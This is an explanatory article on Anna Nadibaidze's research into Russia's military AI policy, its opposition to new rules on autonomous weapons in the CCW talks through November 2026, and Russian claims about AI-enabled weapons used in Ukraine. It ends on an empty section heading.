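# Russia's military AI policy and its stance on autonomous weapons: the AutoNorms research of Anna Nadibaidze

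## The AutoNorms project and Russian thinking on military AI before 2022

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Russia develops weapons with some features of an AWS, and it opposes new international rules on AWS at the United Nations. Anna Nadibaidze, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, has studied how Russian leaders, officers and diplomats talk about this technology and why they want it. Most of this work is part of AutoNorms, a research project on how autonomous weapons change the norms governing the use of force.

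### The AutoNorms project

The European Research Council, an EU research funding body, gave AutoNorms a grant of just under €1.5 million. The project ran from August 2020 to July 2025 at the university's Center for War Studies. Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics who now directs the centre, led the project.

The project uses "norm" to mean a shared understanding of what conduct is appropriate, whether or not it is law. Scholars of international relations have mostly looked for new norms in public debates between states over proposed texts. Bode's premise is that norms also arise from the way armed forces design and use weapons and train people to operate them. In Ruigrok's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (2026), a feature for the research council, Bode gives the example of landmines, which armies used for decades before any convention dealt with them. Calling something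 a norm does not imply approval, since slavery, she says, was once a norm too.

Air defence shows how this can happen. The system detects an object, classifies it as a target and recommends an attack, and a human operator approves or refuses, sometimes with as little as ten seconds to decide. States came to regard this arrangement as normal by buying the systems and training crews on them, without ever agreeing in a treaty that ten seconds of supervision is enough. According to CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, the project's official report to its funder, the team found that such practices had produced a norm of minimal human control, in which a reduced human role in particular decisions to use force counts as appropriate. The practices are widespread. Bode (2020), in *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms*, put the number of systems in use that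 can track targets autonomously at more than 130. Bode et al. (2023) concluded in *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons* that as long as states adopt no legal norms on AWS, their practices will go on shaping the norms of warfare.

The project followed these practices in four settings, which the University of Southern Denmark (2023) lists as military, transnational political, dual-use (technology with both civilian and military purposes) and popular imagination. It began with China, Japan, Russia and the United States and later added France and India. Russia is one of the harder cases because the researchers could not watch Russian exercises. They worked instead from manufacturers' brochures, press releases, interviews and conversations with diplomats at UN meetings. This material is good evidence of how Russian officials and firms describe their weapons, but much weaker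 evidence of what Russian crews do with them, which is where norms begin according to the project's premise.

### Nadibaidze's work on Russia

Nadibaidze joined AutoNorms as a researcher and took her doctorate at Southern Denmark in 2024, with a dissertation on why states pursue AI that used Russia as its case. She is now a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for War Studies, whose page *Anna Nadibaidze* gives her current project as HuMach, a Danish-funded study of how humans and machines share agency in military AI, due to run until July 2028. From September to November 2026 she was also a visiting scholar at the Balsillie School in Canada. The Balsillie School's *Anna Nadibaidze* lists recent articles on American defence start-ups and on AI that supports military decisions, so her attention has moved partly away from Russia. Her main publications on the country are:

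- June 2021: *Russia's Perspective on Human Control and Autonomous Weapons*, a post on the AutoNorms website.
- January 2022: *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia.
- 2022: *Great power identity in Russia's position on autonomous weapons systems*, an article in *Contemporary Security Policy* on Russia's statements at the UN.
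- 2023: *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons*, the comparison of Chinese, Russian and US practices that she wrote with Bode and three other colleagues.
- 2023: *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It*, with Nicolò Miotto, on American and Russian discourse.
- 2024: *Technology in the Quest for Status*, an article in the *Journal of International Relations and Development* on the Russian leadership's AI narrative.

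### Automation, autonomy and the spectrum between them

Nadibaidze begins her 2022 report by distinguishing "automation", "autonomy" and "AI", which writers in Russia and elsewhere often use interchangeably. Automation means giving a machine a task that it carries out by fixed, preprogrammed steps, which keeps its behaviour fairly predictable. Autonomy means giving it a task without detailed rules for each step, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. AI is the ability of a computer, or a computer-controlled robot, to do things that people associate with intelligence. It can raise the level of automation or autonomy in a weapon, but a weapon can act on its own without it. *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, gives the example of mines, which need only a trigger mechanism to operate autonomously once someone has activated them.

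Weapons therefore lie on a spectrum from remotely controlled machines, such as a drone whose pilot chooses every target over a video link, to fully autonomous weapons. Most of the difficult cases fall in between and combine a human operator with automated or autonomous features. Loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and destroy themselves when they strike a target, have no fixed place on the spectrum, because an operator picks the target in some models and the drone's own sensors can do so in others.

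This makes it hard to tell from outside whether anyone has used an AWS. In March 2021 a UN panel suggested that combatants in Libya's civil war had set a Turkish-made loitering munition, the Kargu-2, to select and attack targets by itself. Media around the world reported the first use of a "killer robot". Ten months after the panel's report, Nadibaidze wrote that it was still unclear whether the munition had operated autonomously during the attack.

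Russian military writers have their own vocabulary, including "robotization" and "intellectualization", and the Russian Ministry of Defence has a working definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS). It describes an AWS as unmanned equipment, "not a munition", that performs military and support tasks under remote control, autonomously or through a combination of the two. This definition includes ordinary remote-controlled robots, which the usual definition excludes. On a plain reading, it excludes loitering munitions, which have caused much of the concern about autonomous weapons, because it excludes all munitions.

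### How the Geneva talks work

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty made up of a general framework and five protocols. A ban on autonomous weapons would be a new protocol, like those on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as the Arms Control Association explains in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, but have never agreed on a definition.

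UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* traces the talks to 2013, when Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, reported on autonomous weapons. Informal meetings followed each year from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Every party to the treaty may take part in the group, as may observer states, international organisations and campaigners.

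The CCW works by consensus, whereas the UN General Assembly needs only a majority. The Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* points out that a single state can therefore block a CCW decision or mandate, and that this mattered to the states that chose the forum. Russia has used this power more than once. Together with other opponents of a ban, it prevented the GGE from submitting a report on its work in 2021. In November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the treaty's review conference, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

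The best-known product of the talks is the list of eleven guiding principles that the parties adopted in November 2019. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, reproduces the full text. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought, applies fully to LAWS, and that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Others call for legal review of new weapons, safeguards against their spread to terrorists, and care not to hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The eleventh, new in 2019, concerns how humans and machines interact, but it leaves open how much control a human must have because states could not agree on that. The United States insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone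 phrase from the group's report that year. A government could therefore endorse all eleven principles and still reject any new law, as Russia did.

### What Russia wanted from military AI

Nadibaidze finished her report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so it describes Russian thinking before the war. She worked from open sources: official statements, press releases, news reports, academic and think-tank studies, and articles in Russian military journals such as *Voyennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"). She warns that these sources make it difficult to judge capabilities or spending, but they are well suited to her main subject, which is what Russians in and around the state believed about the technology.

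Analysts often explained Russia's interest in military AI by citing President Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". Nadibaidze accepts that competition mattered but also found several more practical motives. One was geographic: Russia has very long land borders and a large Arctic coast, and its planners hoped that cameras, sensors and drones could replace some of the people who guard them. The head of the state shipbuilding corporation spoke in 2021 of an underwater robot to protect the Arctic shelf and its drilling platforms.

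The armed forces were also short of personnel, with numbers falling, and wanted to rely less on conscripts, so machines that could take over tasks at the front appealed to them. Military experts added that robots would save soldiers' lives and that AI would reduce human error and the mental load on operators. Limited funding was another reason for interest in military AI. The government planned to spend about 2.6% of GDP on national security in 2022, and its budget remained well below those of the United States and China. Some Russian analysts concluded that the country should stop trying to catch up in everything and concentrate on a few technologies that would matter in decades to come.

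Rivalry with the United States made all of this seem more urgent. Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, called combat robots a symbol of the army's revival, a promising export and a signal that Russia was ready to challenge American technological leadership. Putin said in 2019 that AI was a question of "the place of Russia in the world". Officials placed AI among national achievements such as space exploration and nuclear weapons. Nadibaidze concluded from such statements that prestige was a motive in its own right, separate from military need. She later developed this idea into a theory of Russia's great-power identity.

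The statements support the practical motives and prestige about equally well, and they cannot show how much each mattered, because a minister asking for money for drones has reason to mention the border, the shortage of recruits and national greatness in the same speech.

### Plans and institutions

Russia had long been interested in such weapons. The Red Army tested remotely controlled tanks before and during the Second World War, and Soviet engineers built automatic air defences in the Cold War. Formal plans for robotics multiplied after 2014, when the Ministry of Defence adopted a concept for the use of military robots until 2030 and a programme that aimed to make 30% of combat power robotised, or partly or fully autonomous, by 2025. Because Russian writers call remotely controlled vehicles "combat robots", the ministry could in principle have met this goal without fielding any weapon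 that chose its own targets.

A national AI strategy followed in 2019. It dealt mainly with the civilian economy and called using AI to deliberately harm people unacceptable. In 2021 the ministry announced a dedicated AI department and a first military unit equipped with combat robots.

The government also founded new institutions to speed up research. The Advanced Research Foundation, created in 2012, was meant to be Russia's equivalent of DARPA, the Pentagon agency for high-risk research. In 2020 it had about 40 projects under way with laboratories and universities, and its budget for 2021 was an estimated $63 million. In 2018 the Ministry of Defence opened the ERA technopolis, a research town with an AI laboratory, at Anapa on the Black Sea to turn ideas into finished weapons faster. Nadibaidze found that the success of these institutions was disputed. Some Russian observers complained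 that the foundation, unlike DARPA, started few projects itself and mostly supported ideas from elsewhere.

The state ran military AI development in Russia. The largest developer was Rostec, a state corporation with hundreds of subsidiaries, including the Kalashnikov arms group. A few companies outside Rostec did well, notably the drone maker Kronstadt, but they too depended on ministry contracts. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett et al., 2021), a study for the US Defense Department, independently described the same structure and reported worries within Russia that heavy reliance on federal money discouraged initiative and technological risk-taking.

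### Chips, people and patents

Russia was poorly equipped to meet these ambitions. It did not make enough of the hardware that modern AI needs and relied heavily on foreign electronics, especially semiconductors, although its leaders spoke of technological sovereignty, the ability to develop key technologies without depending on other countries. Specialists were leaving, and in 2021, 53% of Russian IT students said they wanted to emigrate. In a 2019 survey, 69% of businesses reported a shortage of AI specialists. Private investment in AI fell by almost a quarter in 2020, and the government planned to invest 5.26 billion roubles (about $70 million) up to 2024, a small sum for a country that hoped to lead the field.

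Between 2005 and 2019 Russia accounted for about 2% of the world's robotics patents but 17% of those in military robotics. Nadibaidze reads the gap as a sign of specific interest in military uses, which seems right, although patent counts measure activity better than quality. The low civilian figure also matters for weapons, because military and civilian AI use largely the same technology and Russia's arms makers had only a small civilian industry to borrow from.

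Russia's technical capabilities by 2022 reflected this. The country was better at automation and remote control than at machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Most of its unmanned vehicles were still in development, and human operators remotely controlled those in service.

### How far to trust the machine

Nadibaidze found that Russian officials disagreed about how much to leave to machines. Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, welcomed weapons that could fight on their own. Others equally close to the arms programme were more cautious. Vitaly Davydov, deputy head of the Advanced Research Foundation, wanted combat robots so that fewer soldiers would die, but he held that humans must always set the machines' tasks and control their actions. Sergei Abramov, an industrial director at Rostec, said in 2019 that many of the company's weapons in development could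 choose a target, but that the operator had to be "100% certain" the target was right before switching one to full autonomy.

Some senior politicians went further and asked for limits. Nikolai Patrushev, secretary of Russia's Security Council, called for regulation of military AI in April 2019, and Defense One's *Did Russia Just Concede a Need to Regulate Military AI?* (2019) described the speech as an apparent change of course. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, suggested restrictions on some uses of AI in 2021. Putin said that AI could assist a president but never be one, because it has no heart, soul or conscience. Nadibaidze links this caution to the memory of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of attack to be a false alarm.

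Russian diplomats told the UN that LAWS did not yet exist, while Shoigu announced at home in 2021 that production of autonomous combat robots had begun. Nadibaidze calls this an "interesting contradiction" and takes it as a sign that the debate inside Russia was still open. But a government that wanted to avoid regulation abroad and impress voters at home would have said the same two things. The disagreement among Shoigu, Davydov and Abramov is better evidence for her view, because all three were speaking to the Russian public. Edmonds and colleagues found a similar division in Russian military writing. Many authors wanted to keep an operator in the decision cycle, for military and ethical reasons, while others thought total autonomy was inevitable, partly because of what they believed the United States intended.

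The doubts had little effect on Russian diplomacy. When Nadibaidze's report appeared, almost three years after Patrushev's speech, Russia still opposed any new regulation at the talks in Geneva.

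## Russia's case against new rules on autonomous weapons

For her 2022 article on Russia's position, Nadibaidze read Russia's papers and listened to its recorded speeches in the available records of the CCW meetings on autonomous weapons. In the statements she collected, which run from 2014 to March 2022, Russian diplomats opposed a treaty, a new protocol, a political declaration and even a voluntary code of conduct. They gave their reasons most fully in the Russian Federation's eighteen-paragraph working paper, *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). Later papers add detail but reach the same conclusion.

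### Existing law

According to the 2021 paper, IHL applies in full to LAWS and does not need to be adapted. An army that uses such a weapon must already protect civilians, avoid unnecessary suffering and respect proportionality. Responsibility for using it lies with the official who gives the weapon its task and orders its use. Before a new weapon is used, Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also obliges states to check whether it would be lawful. Russia says it has a nationwide system for these checks. It considers a mandatory international procedure for LAWS unnecessary and would rather see more states join the protocol, which the United States has never ratified.

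Russia also holds that moral objections alone do not justify a ban. Campaigners often cite the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. The PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a chapter that largely defends the Russian position, argues that the clause applies only to how people program and use a weapon, since nobody can demand humanity from a machine. On this view, states need clear evidence that a weapon could never comply with IHL before they write a new treaty against it.

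The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes IHL and monitors respect for it, does not think the existing law is enough. The ICRC (2021) recommended that states ban autonomous weapons designed to attack people and regulate the others. Much of the difficulty is that the present rules, which require a commander to spare civilians, do not specify how much the commander must know in advance about a target that a sensor will select later.

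The PIR Center chapter concedes that Article 36 checks are national procedures with no international oversight or agreed standards, and that the vast majority of states have no such procedure. If these checks are the main legal safeguard for autonomous weapons, as Russia maintains, then most countries lack that safeguard and outsiders cannot inspect it in the rest.

### Weapons that do not yet exist

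Russian diplomats have also called new rules premature. They told the GGE that fully autonomous weapons did not exist, spoke of "so-called LAWS", and in 2018 dismissed much of the debate as "speculative discussions divorced from reality". They wanted a definition first. In its paper, the Russian Federation asks for one that allows for future technology, satisfies engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists, and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. Otherwise, it argues, states will sort weapons into "good" and "bad" ones according to their political preferences.

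In 2023 Russia offered a narrower definition than the Ministry of Defence's earlier one, which had included remote-controlled robots. As the PIR Center quotes it, the new text covers unmanned equipment that performs combat and support tasks "without any participation of the operator". It still leaves out munitions. Few weapons would qualify, because any participation by an operator puts a system outside the definition.

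Most other states either wanted no definition at this stage or accepted the usual one, which is based on what a weapon can do without a human. A treaty need not begin with a list of weapons. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), an article in favour of regulation, proposes a binding obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, which would apply to any weapon regardless of what its maker called it.

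The CCW's parties also banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had put them into general use. Russia could answer that a laser built to blind causes needless suffering wherever anyone uses it, whereas an autonomous weapon might be lawful in an empty stretch of sea. That distinction is reasonable, but it is an argument about harm and no longer about whether the weapons exist.

The claim that autonomous weapons do not exist has also become harder to defend. In a 2026 Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, pointed to media accounts of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Russia still called new limits premature in November 2026.

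### Human control and the right to define it

Russia has never asked for people to give up control of weapons, and in the 2021 paper it commits to human control over LAWS "no matter how «advanced» these systems may be". The dispute is about who decides what control means. Russia argues that each state should choose its own "forms and methods", and it sees direct steering by an operator as only one way of keeping control.

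The Russian attitude to *meaningful* human control, the standard that many other states favour, changed over four years:

- In 2017 Russia accepted that the concept could be useful to the GGE's discussion.
- In April 2018 its delegates began to worry that others might misinterpret or misuse the term for political purposes. A Russian paper that year predicted that attempts to set universal parameters could "hardly lead to practical results".
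- In March 2019 its representative called any judgement of how "meaningful" control was "purely subjective" and said the concept could become a tool of narrow national interests. In November Russia added that such concepts had no relation to law.
- By September 2021 its written position was that the concept was "only fraught with the risk of politicizing the discussion".

The timing suggests that Russia came to oppose the phrase "meaningful human control" because it had become the core of a proposed treaty that Russia opposed. The phrase was a topic for experts to discuss in 2017, before it took on this role in the treaty proposals of 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) describes proposals from the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, that would prohibit systems too unpredictable or inexplicable for meaningful human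 control and require such control over others. Russia's statements do not prove this motive, but its support for human control in general did not change, so a change of mind about the weapons themselves would not explain the shift.

Russia has a point that the term is vague, since the term's supporters do not agree on what "meaningful" requires. They answer that this is a reason to negotiate. Human Rights Watch reports that they want binding international rules so that standards are consistent across countries and easier to enforce. If each government defines control for itself, other governments cannot show that it has failed to meet the standard.

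The two sides are closer on what control involves in practice. In its 2021 paper, Russia accepts that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, duration of use and area of operation could make it more predictable. In *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako lists further measures from Russia's later submissions, including fail-safes, realistic testing, operator training and the ability to switch a system off. The Red Cross wants many of the same measures to be legal duties, while Russia will discuss them only as options.

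### Fewer errors and fewer civilian deaths

Russia's most positive argument is that autonomy can make war less harmful. The Russian Federation paper says these technologies can reduce the damage caused by an operator's mistakes or "mental or physiological state, ethical, religious or moral values", and can make unintentional attacks on civilians less likely. The PIR Center chapter says that a machine does not act out of revenge, panic, anger or fear.

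It is odd to find moral values on a list of hazards. Soldiers sometimes refuse an unlawful order because of them.

Campaigners object that autonomous weapons can behave unpredictably and so cause new kinds of fatal error. Mako replies in the Lieber Institute article by pointing to the war in Ukraine, in which short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120% more casualties than in 2024. Some of the Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that gives the operator uninterrupted control and the power to abort. Russia describes this sort of safeguard in Geneva, but its operators have used these drones to hunt civilians deliberately.

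These figures are strong evidence against the idea that technical safeguards produce lawful conduct. They are much weaker evidence about autonomy, because people flew most of these drones, and a supporter of the Russian argument could cite them to show how badly humans behave. But that defence fails where the intention is criminal, because a more accurate weapon is as useful to an army that wants to hit civilians as to one that wants to spare them. The claim that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes would need a comparison of their error rates with those of human-operated weapons in similar conditions, and neither Russia nor its critics have produced one.

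### The choice of forum

Russia insists that the talks stay in the CCW and proceed by consensus. In 2018 it praised the convention for balancing humanitarian concerns with the defence interests of states, and its 2021 paper calls moving the subject elsewhere "counterproductive". The PIR Center chapter warns against repeating what happened with the convention on cluster munitions, which a group of states negotiated outside the UN in 2008 and which Russia never joined. It argues that such treaties fragment the disarmament system. The argument has some merit, because a ban does not bind the main producers if they refuse to sign it, and the CCW is one of the few places where Russia, the United States, China and India meet with the states that want a ban.

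Critics object that consensus now works as a veto. In Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office describes how agreement by all turned from an aspiration into a condition "without which action is impossible". This rewards the states most willing to withhold agreement. For this reason, Bode, Huelss and Nadibaidze argued for a legal process outside the CCW in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Amnesty International UK had reported similar thinking among campaigners in December 2021, when a CCW review conference ended without agreement on new law after Russia and the United States opposed it.

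That conference extended the mandate of the GGE, the forum Russia had defended, asking the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

### From the blockage of 2022 to the report of 2026

The GGE met on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Russian delegation objected to holding most of the session formally. It complained that EU restrictions had put it in a "discriminatory position" and said it would block any questions of substance, and delegates spent the time on procedure instead. Russia's legal case did not require it to do this, and its complaint was unrelated to autonomous weapons.

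States that wanted faster progress turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Russia voted against the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, which passed by 152 votes to 4. It voted against another a year later, joined only by Belarus and North Korea, and against another in 2025, when the United States was also opposed. The resolutions imposed no limits on any weapon, and Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes them as encouraging further dialogue. Russia's votes therefore fit its argument about the forum better than its argument about the law. In October 2025, Russia again told the Assembly's disarmament committee that a change of venue would be counterproductive.

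The GGE in Geneva had until September 2026 to finish its work. Its last two sessions were on 2–6 March and 31 August–4 September (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report*). The aim was a non-binding text that could prepare the way for negotiations on prohibitions and regulations (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). On the final day, it was still doubtful whether there would be a text (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

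The group did adopt a document, which Løvold calls heavily watered down. He and Hehir blame Russia and the United States for the cuts. Human rights groups complained that the text weakened the protection of civilians, according to the OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Even so, Russia let the document through, whereas five years earlier it had said it was premature even to discuss negotiating rules of conduct.

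### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and supporters of a treaty had prepared for the one that opened on 16 November. On 22 October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, asked for a strict negotiating mandate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, experts would negotiate for 25 days during 2027 and present a draft protocol the same year. The conference chair proposed two years of talks. The United States proposed five and wanted them to lead to a non-binding agreement.

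On the opening day Konstantin Vorontsov, a deputy department head at the Foreign Ministry, repeated Russia's public position that existing law fully covered autonomous weapons and that the time for further restrictions had not come. RT's *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster, also reports that he hoped for a new mandate for the GGE, as long as it was "balanced" and took account of every party's position.

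#### Observers and the agenda

By then the conference was already in trouble over a separate dispute about when and how observer organisations could speak. On 12 and 13 November Russia had held up two smaller CCW meetings, on explosive remnants of war and on mines and booby traps. It would accept their agendas only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any state complained of a breach, the whole slot had to end. Both meetings closed without adopting an agenda.

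The proposed condition was aimed at the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. A Russian representative accused it of abusing its status to "politicise the discussion". The condition would also have restricted the Red Cross and campaigners. According to Løvold, Ireland called the proposal "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, Germany objected that it would take powers away from the president of the meeting, and the United Kingdom, Panama and the United States also criticised it.

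Russia raised the issue again on 16 November and blocked the conference's agenda, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The other delegations avoided the veto by talking informally behind closed doors. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, notes that this excluded the observers, including the EU. The observers lost even their slot at the end of the day, which was more than Russia had asked for.

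#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Early in the week a clear majority supported a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. The text then shrank in stages, which Løvold followed from Geneva:

| Time | What the draft provided |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording; "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol" |
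| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
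| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The two o'clock draft left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, so it no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to the expressions "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. These details come from delegates' accounts of closed meetings, and Løvold plainly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, but neither disputed expression appears in the resulting text.

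Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. States are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under IHL, and a group of experts will report in 2028. According to a Brazilian diplomat cited by Stanciuc, countries such as Ireland, Austria and Brazil gave way in the last hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing. The deal replaced "possible measures", the wording of the December 2021 mandate, with "an instrument". A binding protocol remains possible under this wording, but Russia can block it again at every later step.

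#### The United States and Russia's isolation

In 2022 Nadibaidze described Russia as increasingly isolated because it saw no reason for any new framework, while several other opponents of a treaty still wanted the GGE to agree on something, such as a code of conduct or a guide to good practice. The United States, India and Israel also opposed a treaty.

That difference had narrowed by November 2026. Washington still favoured voluntary guidelines, but it wanted five more years to discuss them, and Russia had accepted a non-binding text in September. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc. Russia had much less support on the treatment of observers, and even the United States spoke against it. Nadibaidze's description fits the General Assembly vote of 2024 and the quarrel over the agenda well,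 but not the argument over binding law, where other powerful states also resisted binding rules throughout.

The events of the last night may also make Russia look more isolated than it was. Under the consensus rule, Russia's objection was enough to block the word "negotiate", so the United States did not need to object as well.

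## Russian claims about military AI and the weapons used in Ukraine

In May 2021, Shoigu announced combat robots "capable of fighting on their own," which contradicted what Russian diplomats were telling the GGE. Nadibaidze also found that officials advertised AI that Russian weapons did not visibly have, and described strikes that killed civilians as precise and lawful.

Russia's statements in Geneva were also contradictory about whether autonomous weapons existed. In their 2023 comparison of Chinese, Russian and US practices, Bode and colleagues noted that Russian experts treated such weapons as future technology, yet cited experience with existing systems when praising the precision of autonomy. Shoigu may have been exaggerating. If his claims about robots were mostly advertising, the diplomats were right that no such weapon existed yet. The first year of the war supported their position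 more than his.

### The "low-tech" invasion

Before February 2022, many experts expected Russian "killer robots" to play a large part in a war. In April 2022, The Conversation's *Drones over Ukraine* reported that these weapons had hardly appeared and suggested that Russian generals might not trust them. Bode and Nadibaidze also wrote about this that month in a post on the AutoNorms website. The 2023 comparison cites their post for the observation that Russia was making minimal use of AI and autonomy.

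Nadibaidze made the case at length in a March 2023 article that compares what Russians had claimed about particular weapons with what observers could see of them. The article appeared in French, as *La guerre « low-tech » de la Russie contre l'Ukraine a discrédité son récit*, and in English on the site of the Network for Strategic Analysis, a Canadian research group.

The newest claim concerned the Marker, a ground robot. On 29 January 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency who was leading a group of military advisers, said that four Markers were being prepared for tests in Ukraine. He said they would automatically detect and target Abrams and Leopard tanks once Kyiv received them. A Marker had reportedly patrolled the Vostochny cosmodrome in a "fully autonomous" navigation mode, but this doesn't show that it could recognise a tank.

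The KUB, a loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, part of the Kalashnikov group, caused more alarm abroad. After photographs from Kyiv in March 2022 showed one, several articles suggested that Russia might have used a killer robot. But Nadibaidze found that Russian sources said only that the KUB could fly by itself to a target that a person had already selected.

Rostec officials made bolder claims about ZALA's other loitering munition, the Lancet-3. They called it "highly autonomous" and said its optical system helped it to "independently ferret out and destroy a target". The Lancet did carry out some effective attacks, but Nadibaidze saw no way for outsiders to confirm that one had chosen its own target. Later evidence counts against the claim. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the American Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko (2025) describes footage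 from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

ZALA later credited the Lancet with striking a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists consulted for *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) thought the flight path in the video looked like the work of a human pilot. The study, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, also quotes a Lancet operator who says that an AI function called "Ira" takes over in the final approach, after a person has picked the target.

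Russia also relied on the Shahed-131 and Shahed-136, Iranian drones that it adapted. Nadibaidze found no sign that they had sensors or software for recognising targets. The drones were cheap and could reach cities far behind the front. Their importance was hard to reconcile with Putin's repeated assurance that Russian weapons were "ahead of foreign counterparts".

Russian state media said the POM-3, an anti-personnel mine, had a "nanobrain", and the manufacturer's representatives said it could tell soldiers from civilians. Nadibaidze cites two experts, Toby Walsh and Lauren Kahn, who think this is very unlikely to be technically possible.

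Only the Lancet and the POM-3 fit her argument exactly, because in both cases the manufacturer or its parent company made a specific claim about a weapon in use without offering proof. Rogozin was talking about future tests, and the exaggeration about the KUB came largely from abroad. Still, the five cases together support her description of the invasion as low-tech. The pattern also extended beyond AI. Kunertova and Herzog (2025) found that Russian threats and propaganda had created myths about hypersonic missiles, whose military use was unclear.

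### Claims of precision

Russian officials used the same vocabulary to defend their strikes. In April 2022 Shoigu said "elements of AI" had made the launching and targeting systems of the Kalibr and Kinzhal missiles more efficient. Vasily Yelistratov, who became head of the Defence Ministry's AI department that year, said that AI was present in all weapons, especially high-precision ones, and that more intelligent weapons meant fewer losses.

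On 14 July 2022, Kalibr missiles hit a residential area in the city of Vinnytsia, far from the front, and killed more than 20 people. Russian officials said they had used high-precision weapons to strike a meeting of Ukrainian military officials. Bode and colleagues argue that Russia's repeated violations of international humanitarian law suggest it has no intention of complying, whatever weapons it uses. Their argument is an inference about motive, but it does not depend on how well any particular missile worked.

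### Telling whether a weapon acted alone

A drone that can fly with or without an operator looks the same in both modes, so a photograph of the wreck rarely shows which mode it was in. Manufacturers' statements are also unreliable, since autonomy helps to sell a weapon but embarrasses the company when journalists ask about killer robots. After reports that a Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously in Libya, the head of the company that makes it said that the drone could not select and attack a target "[u]nless an operator pushes the button". Nadibaidze adds that "AI" is a vague term, which let Russian officials apply it to their weapons without explaining what they meant.

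Electronic parts are better evidence. Bondar counted 705 components capable of supporting AI among the drone parts that Ukrainian military intelligence had catalogued by January 2026, but she warns that such parts do not prove a drone operated autonomously. A missing radio is more informative, because no operator can have approved the final attack of a drone that has neither an antenna nor a modem. But that drone may only have flown to a point that someone set before launch, as many missiles do. Investigators therefore also need the software, which they seldom get because drones explode and manufacturers can encrypt the memory.

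### Navigation, guidance and the choice of target

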